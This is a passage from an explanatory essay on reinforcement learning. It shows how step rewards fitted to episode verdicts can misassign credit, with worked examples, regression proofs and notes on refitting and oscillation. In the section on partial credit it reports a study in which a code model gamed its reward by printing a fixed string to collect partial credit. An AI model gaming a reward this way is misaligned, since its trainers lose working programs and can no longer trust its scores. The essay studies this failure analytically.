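The same division of credit has a long history in statistics and in the study of voting. In 1948, Wassily Hoeffding showed how to split any function of independent variables into a constant, a *main effect* for each variable, and interactions between two or more of them. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula. The main effect of a variable is the average outcome given that variable's value, minus the overall average. The interaction of two variables is the average outcome given both, minus the averages given each one alone, plus the overall average.

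For a verdict that requires both brakes and gears, the pieces are

- constant: pq
- main effect of the brakes: q(a₁ − p)
- main effect of the gears: p(a₂ − q)
- interaction: (a₁ − p)(a₂ − q)

The additive fit keeps the constant and the main effects and discards the interaction. Because these pieces are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the verdict, and the fit explains the main effects' share of it. Ferrere and colleagues note that when the inputs are correlated, the pieces generally overlap, so their variances no longer add up to the total.

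With more parts, there are also interactions among three, four or more of them. For a conjunctive verdict with equal success rates, interactions among k parts account for a share of the variance equal to the share of failed jobs that miss exactly k parts. With ten parts and a success rate of 0.5, interactions among five parts account for the largest share, about 25%. The main effects account for only about 1%, so the additive fit leaves about 99% of the variance unexplained.

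In 1965, John Banzhaf proposed measuring a committee member's power as the fraction of all the ways the other members could vote in which that member's vote changes the result. Hammer and Holzman (1992), in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*, proved that this fraction is the member's coefficient in the best linear approximation of the committee's decision, when all combinations of votes count equally.

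A conjunctive verdict is like a committee in which every member has a veto. With five members, one member's yes changes the outcome only if the other four all vote yes, which happens in one of the 16 combinations of their votes. Each member's Banzhaf index is therefore 1/16, or 0.0625, the same as the credit for each bicycle part at a success rate of 0.5. Marichal and Mathonet extended the index to members who vote yes independently, each with any given probability. If the other four each vote yes 90% of the time, the index rises to 0.66.

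The credit for a part is thus the probability that it would have decided the verdict, given how the data-collecting policy treated the other parts. This probability would help a committee member, who controls only one vote, decide whether to attend. The trained agent is in a different position because it controls all five parts.

The voting results also show what the fit gets right. Hammer and Holzman proved that a variable that never affects the outcome gets a coefficient of zero, and that a variable that never lowers the outcome doesn't get a negative one. Marichal and Mathonet's results extend both properties to independent data with unequal success rates. So, with independent data, the fit will not penalize a required part or reward an irrelevant one, and all the distortion in the repair example comes from the size of the credits.

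Hammer and Holzman studied a fit that has to be exact for the complete job and for the untouched one, which makes the credits add up to 1, the value of a pass. With five interchangeable parts, each gets a credit of 1/5. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort, gives the same result. Marichal and Mathonet showed that the Shapley value is an average of the fitted credits over all success rates from 0 to 1. When all five parts are required, the fitted credit at success rate p is p⁴, which averages 1/5 over that range.

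With an equal split, credit no longer depends on who collected the data, but 0.2 is enough reward for the adjustments and not for the wheel. The agent would therefore do the other four parts and fail the inspection. Forcing the fit to be exact at the two extremes can also give an irrelevant variable a non-zero coefficient, which is −1/12 in one of Hammer and Holzman's examples.

A split that gives each adjustment a credit of 0.12 and the wheel 0.52 would work, because the credits add up to 1 and cover every cost. But no rule based on the verdicts alone could find this split, because the verdicts contain no information about the costs.

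### Partial credit and exploration

Many people who train agents give partial credit on purpose. With ten required parts and a success rate of 0.5 for each, only one job in 1,024 passes, and an agent that gets no reward for the rest has little to learn from. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes the dilemma for language models that must follow several instructions at once. Rewarding only the responses that satisfy every constraint gives a sparse signal, and rewarding the fraction satisfied gives an ambiguous one. On this view, partial credit is useful because it leads the agent towards finished work.

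The argument is good for a reward built by checking each part, but much weaker for rewards fitted to verdicts. With ten parts and a success rate of 0.5 on each, the fitted credit is only 0.002 per part. If the master judges 1,000 such jobs, there is more than a one in three chance that none of them pass. All the verdicts are then 0, and the fit gives no credit to any part, because regression can only spread the information in the verdicts over the steps.

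Partial credit has mixed results even when the checks are separate. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs. They compared an all-or-nothing reward, which was 1 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise, with a fractional reward equal to the share of tests passed. In the main experiment, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the fractional reward led early in training, but the lead faded. At the end, the model solved 40.9% of test problems in a single attempt with the fractional reward and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. Given 16 attempts per problem, it solved 55.6% with the fractional reward and 57.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward also did better at 16 attempts in the three other combinations of model and algorithm they tried.

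Their explanation is that passing more tests does not always mean being closer to a correct program. In one problem, the program must compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests, but it ran out of time on the rest because the numbers became enormous. Another attempt used a better method but scored lower because it contained a bug. Training on the fractional reward therefore made the unworkable approach more likely and the promising one less likely.

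To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had another language model sort the failures on 392 problems, none of which the original model had solved, into near misses and wrong approaches. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the problems. In 116 of those, the best-scoring wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. The sorting relies on a model's judgement, but the pattern fits the training results.

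Partial credit can also hinder an agent's learning even when partly correct work is a step towards a correct answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues analysed which outputs become more likely during policy-gradient training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). In the simplest case, the score that determines an output's probability grows at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. The score of a common but mediocre output can therefore grow faster than that of a rare but excellent one.

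Suppose a model has only three possible outputs for a task with two constraints. It produces the one that satisfies both constraints 1% of the time, the one that satisfies exactly one 30% of the time, and the one that satisfies neither the rest of the time. If each satisfied constraint earns 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. The score of the fully correct output then grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.84, or 0.0084, while the score of the half-correct output grows at 0.3 × 0.34, or 0.102, about twelve times as fast. If the half-correct output earns nothing, only the fully correct output's score grows.

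Shang and colleagues proved that the attraction to mediocre outputs can stall progress for an arbitrarily long time. They concluded that partial credit can be harmful if the model starts out noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones. Their proof assumes exact gradients, so even a rare success always has some influence. The best argument for partial credit is that, in practice, a model has to happen to produce a correct answer before it can learn from it.

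When partial credit is easier to earn than a pass, a model learns to aim for partial credit. *Agnostics* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model was trained to write Lua programs. A program earned 1 if it passed all its tests and 0.2 if it ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer. The model's total partial reward rose faster than its total full reward. Many of its programs just printed a fixed string such as "0" regardless of the problem, and it scored far below a comparison model on held-out problems from the training set.

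This was a rational response to the reward. Suppose an honest attempt passes 5% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, and otherwise crashes. It earns 0.15 on average, while a program that prints "0" earns 0.2 every time. The agent that adjusts four parts of the bicycle and leaves the wheel makes the same kind of choice.

Partial credit is most useful when the agent almost never succeeds, when partly finished work leads to finished work, and when finishing earns more reward than stopping halfway. Once the agent succeeds fairly often, it no longer needs partial credit. For the first third of training, Li and colleagues rewarded the fraction of tests passed, then switched to all-or-nothing reward. The final model did about as well as one trained with all-or-nothing reward throughout, so the early partial credit brought no lasting gain or harm.

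An additive fit changes in the opposite direction, giving the most credit for unfinished work when the agent least needs encouragement. In the five-part job, the credit for a single part is 0.06 when the apprentice does each part half the time and 0.66 when the apprentice does each part 90% of the time.

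## What happens when order or consistency decides the verdict?

When every part is required and the data are independent, the credit for a part may be too small, but it is never negative. This is not guaranteed when the verdict depends on order or consistency. The same action can then be right at one step and wrong at another, and the fit can favour the wrong action.

### A key and a door

Suppose an agent takes two steps. At each step it either fetches a key (K) or tries to open a door (D). The verdict is 1 if it fetches the key and then opens the door, and 0 for the other three sequences. The step record shows the action, but not the time or whether the agent is holding the key. In the judged episodes, the agent chose K independently at each step with probability ρ.

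The fit has only two unknowns, r(K) and r(D). If N is the number of Ks in an episode, the fitted sum is 2r(D) + N[r(K) − r(D)], which is a straight line in N. Fitting step rewards therefore amounts to an ordinary regression of the verdict on the number of Ks, and the slope is the credit for K over D:

r(K) − r(D) = Cov(Y, N) / Var(N)

The variance of N is 2ρ(1 − ρ). The verdict is 1 with probability ρ(1 − ρ), and N is always 1 when that happens, so the average of Y times N is also ρ(1 − ρ). Subtracting the product of the two averages, ρ(1 − ρ) × 2ρ, gives a covariance of ρ(1 − ρ)(1 − 2ρ). Dividing by the variance leaves

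r(K) − r(D) = (1 − 2ρ) / 2

The line must also pass through the average of the data, so r(K) = (1 − ρ)²/2 and r(D) = ρ²/2.

At ρ = 0.4, fetching the key earns 0.18 and trying the door earns 0.08. The agent maximises its fitted reward by fetching the key twice, so it never opens the door and never passes, whereas the data-collecting policy passed 24% of the time. If ρ is above 0.5, trying the door earns more than fetching the key, so the agent tries the locked door twice. At exactly 0.5, all four sequences have a fitted sum of 0.25, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

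The fit gives a higher reward to whichever action was rarer in the data. Episodes with no K or two Ks always fail, and episodes with one K pass half the time, so the average verdict peaks at N = 1. The regression fits a straight line to this peak. At ρ = 0.4, 36% of the episodes have no K and 16% have two, so the rising side has more data and the line slopes upwards, which favours K.

A different fitting method would not help. Whatever the two rewards are, the total for K then D is r(K) + r(D), which is halfway between the totals for K twice and D twice, so it can't be higher than both.

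Geneticists have long used the same regression. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* explains that R. A. Fisher measured the effect of a gene by regressing a trait on the number of copies an individual carries (0, 1 or 2). The key-and-door verdict corresponds to a gene for which one copy is better than none or two. *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) gives the formula for this case, and the slope again contains the factor 1 − 2p, where p is the gene's frequency. The straight line explains none of the variation the gene causes when p is one half, and nearly all of it when the gene is very rare or very common. But for the key and the door, the line can never explain more than half of the variance, because it gives both orders the same prediction.

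### Adding the step number

If the record also shows the step number, the fit can value K at the first step separately from K at the second. The verdict is then conjunctive, requiring K at the first step, which the data-collecting policy did with probability ρ, and D at the second, which it did with probability 1 − ρ. The credit for each part equals the probability of the other, so K gets 1 − ρ more credit than D at the first step, and D gets ρ more than K at the second. At ρ = 0.4, these differences are 0.6 and 0.4.

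| Sequence | Verdict | Fitted sum without step number | Fitted sum with step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, D | 1 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| K, K | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| D, D | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| D, K | 0 | 0.26 | −0.24 |

With the step number included, two of the predictions stay the same, and the two that the first fit had to keep equal now differ. The fit is still inexact, but the correct sequence now has the highest total for every ρ between 0 and 1.

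### The key at any time before the door

This repair works because each step in the correct sequence comes at a fixed time, which isn't true of many ordered tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* gives the example of serving food only to someone who has washed their hands and done nothing since to make them dirty. The reward model can't determine from the step number whether the person's hands are clean.

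The treasure tasks of Early and colleagues include both kinds. Adding the step number to the record would supply everything missing when the treasure's value changes halfway through the episode, or when the treasure zone moves back and forth at a constant speed. It would not be enough for the task with the key, or for one where time spent in a charging zone increases the treasure's value, because two agents in these tasks can be in the treasure zone at the same step and deserve different rewards.

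Rewards that depend on the step number can sometimes work when the verdict requires only that one action come sometime before another. Suppose the agent chooses the key (K) or the door (D) at each of three steps and passes if any K comes before any D. If each step in the data is independently K with probability ρ, the fit gives K a credit of 1 − ρ over D at the first step and D a credit of ρ over K at the last. The agent therefore starts with the key and finishes with the door, which always passes.

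Problems arise when the agent must also do something else, such as post a letter (L) at any one of the three steps. The passing sequences are then K-D-L, K-L-D and L-K-D. In the data, the agent chose L 50% of the time, K 30% and D 20%, independently at each step, so it passed 9% of its episodes.

As with two options, the fitted reward for an option at a given step is the average verdict of the episodes that have it there, apart from a constant. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived this for any number of options, with several agents acting at once instead of one agent acting several times. For the letter task, the averages are:

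| Step | Key | Door | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

The plan with the highest fitted reward is to fetch the key, open the door, and open the door again. An agent that follows it always fails because it never posts the letter. Opening the door at the second step completes an episode if the agent fetches the key before and posts the letter after, and letters were common in the data. Posting the letter at the second step completes an episode only if the agent fetches the key before and opens the door after, which was a rarer combination.

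Including the step number partly works here, since the plan puts the key first and a door last. If the overseer had accepted only K-L-D, the fit would have given the letter a positive value at the second step and the other two actions zero, and the agent would have passed every time. Allowing three timetables makes the task easier to pass by chance, but it leads the fit to combine steps from different timetables.

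When chance affects an episode, the right action at a given step may also depend on what has already happened. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, give a two-step example in which the score is the smaller of two rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 at random, whatever the agent does. Which of two actions is better at the second step depends on that first reward, so knowing the step number is not enough and the agent also needs to know the reward.

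The missing information is often small. If the agent must fetch a key at any time before reaching a door, the record only needs to show whether it has fetched the key yet. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a small program that follows the episode and stores such facts in its internal state. An ordinary step reward is a program with only one state. The key-and-door task needs a second state for the time after the agent has the key.

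### Two projects and time for only one

When the verdict depends on whether steps match, their order is irrelevant, and recording the step number can even do harm. Suppose an agent has two projects that each need two parts, but time for only two parts in total. It passes if both parts belong to the same project. The step record shows the step number and which project the agent worked on, but not what it has already finished.

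In the data, the agent worked on project 1 with probability p at the first step and, independently, with probability q at the second. It passes with probability q if it starts on project 1 and 1 − q if it starts on project 2. The credit for choosing project 1 at the first step is the difference, 2q − 1. Likewise, the credit for choosing it at the second step is 2p − 1.

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.45, the credits for project 1 are −0.1 at the first step and +0.2 at the second. The best plan under the fitted credits is to work on project 2 first and then project 1.

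| First step | Second step | Share of the data | Verdict | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | Project 1 | 27% | 1 | 0.56 |
| Project 1 | Project 2 | 33% | 0 | 0.36 |
| Project 2 | Project 1 | 18% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Project 2 | Project 2 | 22% | 1 | 0.46 |

The policy that collected the data passed 49% of the time, but the trained agent always fails. The sequence with the highest sum of fitted step rewards was in the data, and every episode that followed it got a verdict of 0.

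Each step's credit is correct if the other step stays the same. The agent usually finished on project 2, so starting on project 2 would have raised its pass rate. It usually started on project 1, so finishing on project 1 would also have raised its pass rate. The trained agent makes both changes, so it still works on one part of each project, but in the opposite order.

More data makes this failure more certain. With 100 judged episodes, the sampling error in the first credit is about as large as the credit itself. About one time in six, exactly one of the two credits has the wrong sign, and the agent then passes every time. With unlimited data, this sign error never happens.

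Small differences in the data can have large effects. The pass rate of the data-collecting policy is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which equals

½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

If the same project is the more common choice at both steps, the pass rate in the data is above one half, both credits favour that project, and the trained agent always passes. If the more common choice differs between the steps, the pass rate in the data is below one half and the trained agent always fails. Raising q from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the pass rate in the data from 49% to 51%, but raises the trained agent's pass rate from 0 to 100%.

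The quality of the fit doesn't show whether the trained agent will pass or fail. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.45, the step rewards explain only 5% of the variance in the verdict, which might make an engineer suspicious. But if the agent starts on project 1 in 90% of episodes and finishes on project 2 in 90%, they explain 78%, and the trained agent still always fails. The fitted sum for its plan is 1.62, although the highest possible verdict is 1. If the agent instead chose project 1 in 90% of episodes at each step, the fit would also explain 78% of the variance, but the trained agent would always pass.

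Hill and colleagues describe a two-gene model with the same structure, in which trait values are highest when an individual's variants of the two genes match. The genes' separate effects account for 88% of the variance in the trait when both variants have a frequency of 0.1, 14% when both are at 0.4, and none when both are at 0.5. They use such results to explain why most measured genetic variation looks additive even though genes interact.

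Removing the step number from the record would fix the agent's choices in this example. The fit would then give each project a single value, and at p = 0.6 and q = 0.45 project 1 would be worth about 0.05 more than project 2, so the agent would choose project 1 at both steps and pass. But forcing both steps to share the same rewards is what caused the failure in the key-and-door task, so whether the record should include the step number depends on the kind of verdict.

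### Why the direction can reverse

As in the bicycle repairs, each credit is the slope of the pass rate, measured at the data-collecting policy's action frequencies. Marichal and Mathonet proved that this holds for any verdict when the data are independent, so the shape of the pass rate determines whether the credits can favor the wrong actions.

When two parts are required, the pass rate is pq, which rises with both p and q, so the slope always points towards the finished job, however shallow or steep it is. For the two projects, the pass rate is shaped like a saddle, highest at the two opposite corners where the agent does the same project twice and lowest at the other two. At a point between the corners, the slope may lead towards a high corner or a low one.

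An agent that changed its habits only slightly in the direction the credits favour would do a little better. If it starts from p = 0.6 and q = 0.45 and moves in a straight line towards the fitted plan, its pass rate rises from 49% to just over 50% about an eighth of the way along, then falls to 0 at the fitted plan. Refitting along the way would give different credits.

Mathematicians call a verdict *monotone* if each step has a choice that never lowers it, whatever the agent does at the other steps. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) shows in an appendix that the credit for that choice is then a probability, so it cannot be negative and never favours the worse choice. The key-and-door verdict becomes monotone once the record includes the step number, because K is never worse at the first step and D is never worse at the second. Relabelling the choices cannot make the matching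 verdict monotone, because the better project at one step always depends on the project at the other.

Even a job in which every part matters can lose this protection if the overseer gives a positive score for not starting. Suppose the master mechanic gives 1 for a finished bicycle, 0 for a half-finished one, and 0.5 for one that the apprentice left alone, because nobody took it apart. The credit for careful brake work is then 1.5q − 0.5, where q is how often the apprentice does the gears carefully. This credit is negative if q is below one third, so data from an apprentice who rarely does careful gear work will discourage careful brake work.

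Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a larger version with six agents acting at once. In the climb game, the team scores 6 if all six agents choose a certain action, 3 if none of them does, and 0 otherwise. They trained neural networks on 100,000 random combinations of actions. Networks that learned a separate value for each agent did not identify the best combination. Under random play, an agent that chooses the action needed for the top score receives an average score of 0.02, compared with 0.40 for an agent that avoids it. Of all the networks they tried, only one that gave a value to every pair of agents ranked the best combination correctly.

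Another of their games requires exactly one of the six agents to send a telegram. The team scores 6 if one agent sends it and 0 otherwise. The networks overrated the outcome in which nobody sends anything. The exact additive fit also overrates it. Sending gets a credit of −0.75 for every agent, because in random play another agent usually sends a telegram too. The plan with the highest fitted score is therefore for all six to stay silent, which actually scores 0. A single agent that had to send exactly one message, at any of six steps, would also learn from its verdicts to stay silent. Including the step number in the fit would not help, because all six steps are equally good.

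The two kinds of verdict also differ in what a more flexible step reward could express. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) study rewards with a discount that can vary from step to step. The value of an episode is the reward for its first step plus the value of the rest multiplied by a discount between 0 and 1. A conjunctive verdict fits this form exactly. Quick brake work gets a discount of 0, so later steps add nothing, and careful brake work gets a discount of 1, so careful gear work afterwards earns its full reward of 1.

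The discount can weaken or remove a preference about later steps, but it cannot reverse one. Bowling and colleagues show that additive step rewards therefore cannot express the task of taking different actions in two states. If the first step changes which second action is better, the discount would have to be negative. The two-project example fails for the same reason, because the agent should stay with whichever project it starts.

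## Does refitting as the policy improves remove the distortion?

In the two-project example, each credit was correct for an agent that changed one habit slightly, but the agent failed because it changed both completely. An obvious remedy is to change the policy a little, collect new verdicts, refit the step rewards and repeat. Ren and colleagues describe their method as such a loop, in which the reward model improves as the agent gathers experience. Refitting works if each policy change is small and each fit uses new verdicts. If the agent optimises fully between fits, it can alternate between failing plans forever.

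### Why a small step goes the right way

A policy has adjustable numbers, called parameters, that set the probabilities of its actions. The *policy gradient* is the list of rates at which the average score changes as each parameter changes. At the policy that collected the data, the reward fitted by least squares has the same policy gradient as the verdict.

Let e be an episode's residual, let g be any function of the step record that the reward model can represent, and let G be the sum of g over the episode. Adding c times g to the fitted reward changes the mean squared error to

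E[(e − cG)²] = E[e²] − 2c·E[eG] + c²·E[G²]

where E means the average over episodes. If E[eG] were not zero, a small c of the same sign would reduce the error. The fit already has the smallest possible error, so E[eG] must be zero. As long as the fit includes a constant, this means that the residual is uncorrelated with every additive function of the step records.

The second fact concerns the probability of an episode, which is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows them. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not depend on the policy's parameters θ. The gradient of the log probability is therefore

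S = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. This quantity is the *score* of the episode, in the statistician's sense of the word, and it is a sum over steps. Peters and Schaal (2008) use it to write the policy gradient as the average of the total reward times S. The same formula works for any number attached to an episode, including a verdict, so the gradient of the average verdict is E[Y·S].

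Since the verdict is the fitted sum plus the residual,

E[Y·S] = E[(fitted sum)·S] + E[e·S]

S is an additive function of the step records, so the last term is zero. The term before it is the policy gradient of the fitted reward, which completes the proof. Unlike the earlier result that each credit is a slope of the pass rate, this one does not require independent choices. The choices can depend on the state, and the environment can be random.

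The proof requires unlimited data from the current policy and a reward model flexible enough to represent each term of S. A penalty that pulls the fit away from least squares generally breaks the equality. The step record must also include everything the policy observes, because otherwise S depends on information that the reward model lacks.

The key-and-door task shows why this last condition matters. Suppose the agent fetches the key with probability 0.4 at each step, and the record omits the step number. If the agent cannot tell the steps apart either, it has one probability to adjust, and the fitted reward gives the correct slope of 0.2. If the agent can tell them apart, the true slopes are +0.6 for fetching the key at the first step and −0.4 at the second. The fitted reward gives +0.1 for both, so even a tiny update moves the second choice in the wrong direction.

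If an unpenalised fit to a limited batch of episodes can represent S, its residuals are exactly uncorrelated with S within that batch. Multiplying each fitted sum by S and averaging therefore gives the same gradient estimate as using the verdicts, with the same noise. The step rewards still help because the update for an action can leave out the rewards that came before it, and because the agent can run extra episodes that nobody has to judge.

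### Older algorithms that use the same fact

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a similar result for a *critic*, a model that estimates the expected total reward after taking an action in a state. They called a critic *compatible* with a policy if its gradient with respect to its own parameters equals the gradient of the policy's log probabilities. When such a critic is fitted by least squares to data from the current policy, it gives the exact policy gradient even if it models the rewards poorly.

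They also proved that the policy gradient shrinks to zero if the critic is refitted before every update and the updates get smaller on a suitable schedule. Because the additive fit gives the same gradient as the verdict, a similar argument applies to small updates with refitted step rewards.

Peters and Schaal's *episodic natural actor-critic* is closer still to the additive fit. It takes one equation from each episode,

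w·S + J₀ = R

where R is the episode's total reward, J₀ is a constant, and w is a list of coefficients, one per policy parameter. Least squares finds w and J₀. Since S is a sum over steps, this is an additive fit with a step reward of w·∇ log π(a | s). Peters and Schaal derive it for totals of real step rewards, but the regression uses only the total, so a verdict can take its place.

The coefficients w are the *natural gradient*, the direction that improves the average score fastest for a given change in the probabilities of whole episodes. An ordinary gradient measures change in the parameters instead, so its direction depends on how the designer chose to express the policy, while the natural gradient's does not.

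In the two-project example, let the parameters be the log-odds of choosing project 1 at each step, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of project 1's probability to project 2's. The two coefficients in w are 2q − 1 and 2p − 1, which equal the credits from the additive fit. So an agent that shifts its log-odds in proportion to its credits follows the natural gradient of the pass rate.

Peters and Schaal compare a compatible critic to a line fitted to data from a parabola. The line's slope depends on which branch the data come from. This dependence is useful for a policy gradient because the agent needs the slope at its current position.

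### Optimising fully, then refitting

*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) showed that the natural gradient moves a policy towards the action that the fitted values rank highest. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (Wagner, 2011) used this connection to describe full optimisation as a natural-gradient step of infinite length. Adding a large enough multiple of the credits −0.1 and +0.2 to the log-odds pushes the probabilities of project 1 to 0 and 1 respectively, producing the plan that always fails.

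Suppose the agent adopts this plan, project 2 first and then project 1, but departs from it 5% of the time at each step to keep exploring. The overseer judges a large new batch of episodes, in which p is 0.05 and q is 0.95. The credit for project 1 is now 2q − 1 = +0.9 at the first step and 2p − 1 = −0.9 at the second. Both credits have changed sign, so the new best plan is project 1 first and then project 2, which also always fails.

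| Fit | p in the data | q in the data | Credit for project 1, first step | Credit for project 1, second step | Plan the agent adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 2, then 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 1, then 2 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.9 | +0.9 | 2, then 1 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 1, then 2 |

The cycle never ends, and more verdicts per round would not stop it. From the second fit onwards, 9.5% of the judged episodes pass, all of them because the agent departed from its plan at exactly one step. Because of these successes, the step rewards from each fit favor a change at both steps. These rewards explain about 90% of the variance in the verdicts, up from 5% in the first round, so an engineer who checks only the quality of the fit would see a large improvement. Any exploration rate below 50% produces the same cycle.

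Wagner gives an example with the same structure as the key-and-door task. Two states look identical to the agent, and it earns a reward only by going left in the first and right in the second. Methods that always choose the action with the highest estimated value alternate between always going left and always going right. Likewise, an agent that fully optimises the key-and-door rewards without a step number alternates between fetching the key twice and trying the door twice. Small policy updates with refitting would lead the agent to choose each action half the time. It would then pass 25% of the time, which is the best it can do without telling the steps apart.

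Sutton and colleagues note that several standard methods can fail to settle on any policy even if they find the best approximation before every policy change. Incomplete fitting, the usual explanation for unstable learning, therefore does not explain this failure.

A softer rule for choosing actions does not solve the problem either. Suppose the agent sets its odds of choosing project 1 at each step to e^(credit/T), where a larger T makes its choices more random. With T = 1, the first fit moves p to about 0.48 and q to 0.55. Each later fit roughly halves their distances from 0.5, so the agent ends up choosing at random and passes half the time. With T = 0.25, it approaches a cycle that alternates between the two failing plans, and it follows each plan about 96% of the time during that plan's turn.

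Even if both probabilities start above 0.5, the agent with T = 0.25 settles at a pass rate of about 96% instead of 100%. More generally, Wagner (2013), in *Optimistic Policy Iteration and Natural Actor-Critic*, proved that a large class of soft methods, which may avoid oscillation, can never converge to an optimal policy except in one unusual case.

Full optimisation can also end with the agent doing nothing. In the five-part bicycle repair, data from an apprentice who did each part 80% of the time led the agent to do the four adjustments and skip the wheel. If the agent explores 5% of the time on each part, the next fit gives the wheel a credit of 0.81 and each adjustment a credit of 0.04. The agent then rebuilds the wheel and skips the adjustments, which gives a net result of −0.5 without exploration. The fit to data from that policy puts every credit close to zero, so the agent stops working,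 and later fits do not lead it to start again.

### Taking small steps instead

Suppose the agent changes each probability by only one tenth of its credit before collecting new verdicts, and keeps both probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95 so that it continues to explore. As before, its pass rate is J = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½), whose slopes are the two credits. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.45, with enough verdicts at each fit to make sampling error negligible, the agent does the following:

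| Updates so far | p | q | Credit, first step | Credit, second step | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.450 | −0.10 | +0.20 | 49.0% |
| 1 | 0.590 | 0.470 | −0.06 | +0.18 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 0.584 | 0.488 | −0.02 | +0.17 | 49.8% |
| 3 | 0.582 | 0.505 | +0.01 | +0.16 | 50.1% |
| 10 | 0.663 | 0.647 | +0.29 | +0.33 | 54.8% |
| 16 | 0.950 | 0.950 | +0.90 | +0.90 | 90.5% |

The second credit is larger than the first, so q rises faster than p falls. Once q passes 0.5, the first credit changes sign and both habits move towards project 1. The remaining failures all come from exploration.

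The agent could move much faster. If it changes each probability by the full credit, it reaches 0.95 at both steps in three updates. But if it changes each by three times the credit, it falls into the same cycle as the agent that optimises fully. The safe update size depends on how the pass rate varies away from the current policy, which the fitted rewards do not show.

Small policy updates also keep the bicycle agent from learning to skip the wheel. Suppose the agent starts with a success rate of 0.8 on every part, and each update adds 0.1 × (credit − cost) to a part's rate. The wheel's credit starts at 0.41, below its cost of 0.5, so the agent does slightly less wheel work at first. But it also does the adjustments more often, which makes the wheel more likely to decide the verdict. By the third fit, the wheel's credit is 0.56, and from then on the agent learns to do the complete job.

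If the success rates start at 0.5, however, every credit is below cost, and small policy updates lead the agent to do nothing, as full optimisation did. Refitting cannot help because the fitted reward already has the correct gradient, and the true net result falls with each small increase in work. An agent following the gradient of the verdicts directly would also end up doing nothing.

Following a gradient can also end at a point that is not a local optimum. If the two-project agent starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, its credits are −0.2 and +0.2. Both probabilities approach 0.5, where both credits are zero and the pass rate is only 50%. With real data, sampling error would probably push the agent off this point and towards one of the projects.

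### Old episodes and too few new ones

Verdicts are expensive, so engineers have good reason to reuse old ones. Many algorithms store past episodes in a *replay buffer* and train on samples from it. The step rewards are then fitted to episodes from a mixture of policies, but the equal-gradient proof applies only when they are fitted to episodes from the current policy.

Suppose the two-project agent has raised q from 0.45 to 0.55 while p has stayed at 0.6. The correct credit for project 1 at the first step is now +0.10. If nine tenths of the buffer comes from the old policy, the average q in the data is 0.46, and the fitted credit is −0.08. The agent would keep learning to start on project 2 after the reason to do so had disappeared.

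In an earlier paper, *Natural Actor-Critic*, Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal discount the critic's accumulated statistics after each policy update. Under suitable conditions, their method converges to the true natural gradient if it discards those statistics completely.

Discarding old episodes leaves fewer verdicts for each fit. Peters and Schaal's regression has one more unknown than the policy has parameters, and it needs at least as many episodes as unknowns. Their simulated movement tasks used policies with ten parameters, which require at least eleven episodes. A policy with a million parameters would need more than a million new verdicts for every update, unless the engineer added a penalty or some other restriction to the regression.

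The minimum number of episodes gives an exact answer only if the equations have no error. The two-project agent has two parameters, so three different episodes determine the fit. With any three of the four possible sequences, the fit matches all three verdicts and gives credits of +1 or −1. The correct credits at p = 0.6 and q = 0.45 are −0.1 and +0.2. As with the bicycle repairs, the interaction acts like noise in a small sample.

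Ren and colleagues point out that an agent usually has far fewer verdicts than steps. Many different step rewards can then fit the verdicts well, including some that are of little use for training. Their penalty on differences between rewards within an episode helps choose among them, but it means the gradients are no longer exactly equal.

Even a simple policy may need many verdicts. Near the start of the two-project example, a credit estimated from n episodes has a standard error of about 1/√n. After three updates, the first credit is about 0.01, so reducing the error to that size would take about 10,000 verdicts. The agent does not need such accuracy at every update, because errors in separate batches tend to cancel over many small steps. An agent that reuses one batch repeats the same errors each time.

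### What happens without step rewards

An agent can also skip the additive fit and train a critic directly on the delayed reward. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) identifies two problems, off-policy bias and fixed point bias, that arise when the critic takes only the current state and action as input. Both can occur even when the delayed reward is a sum of step rewards.

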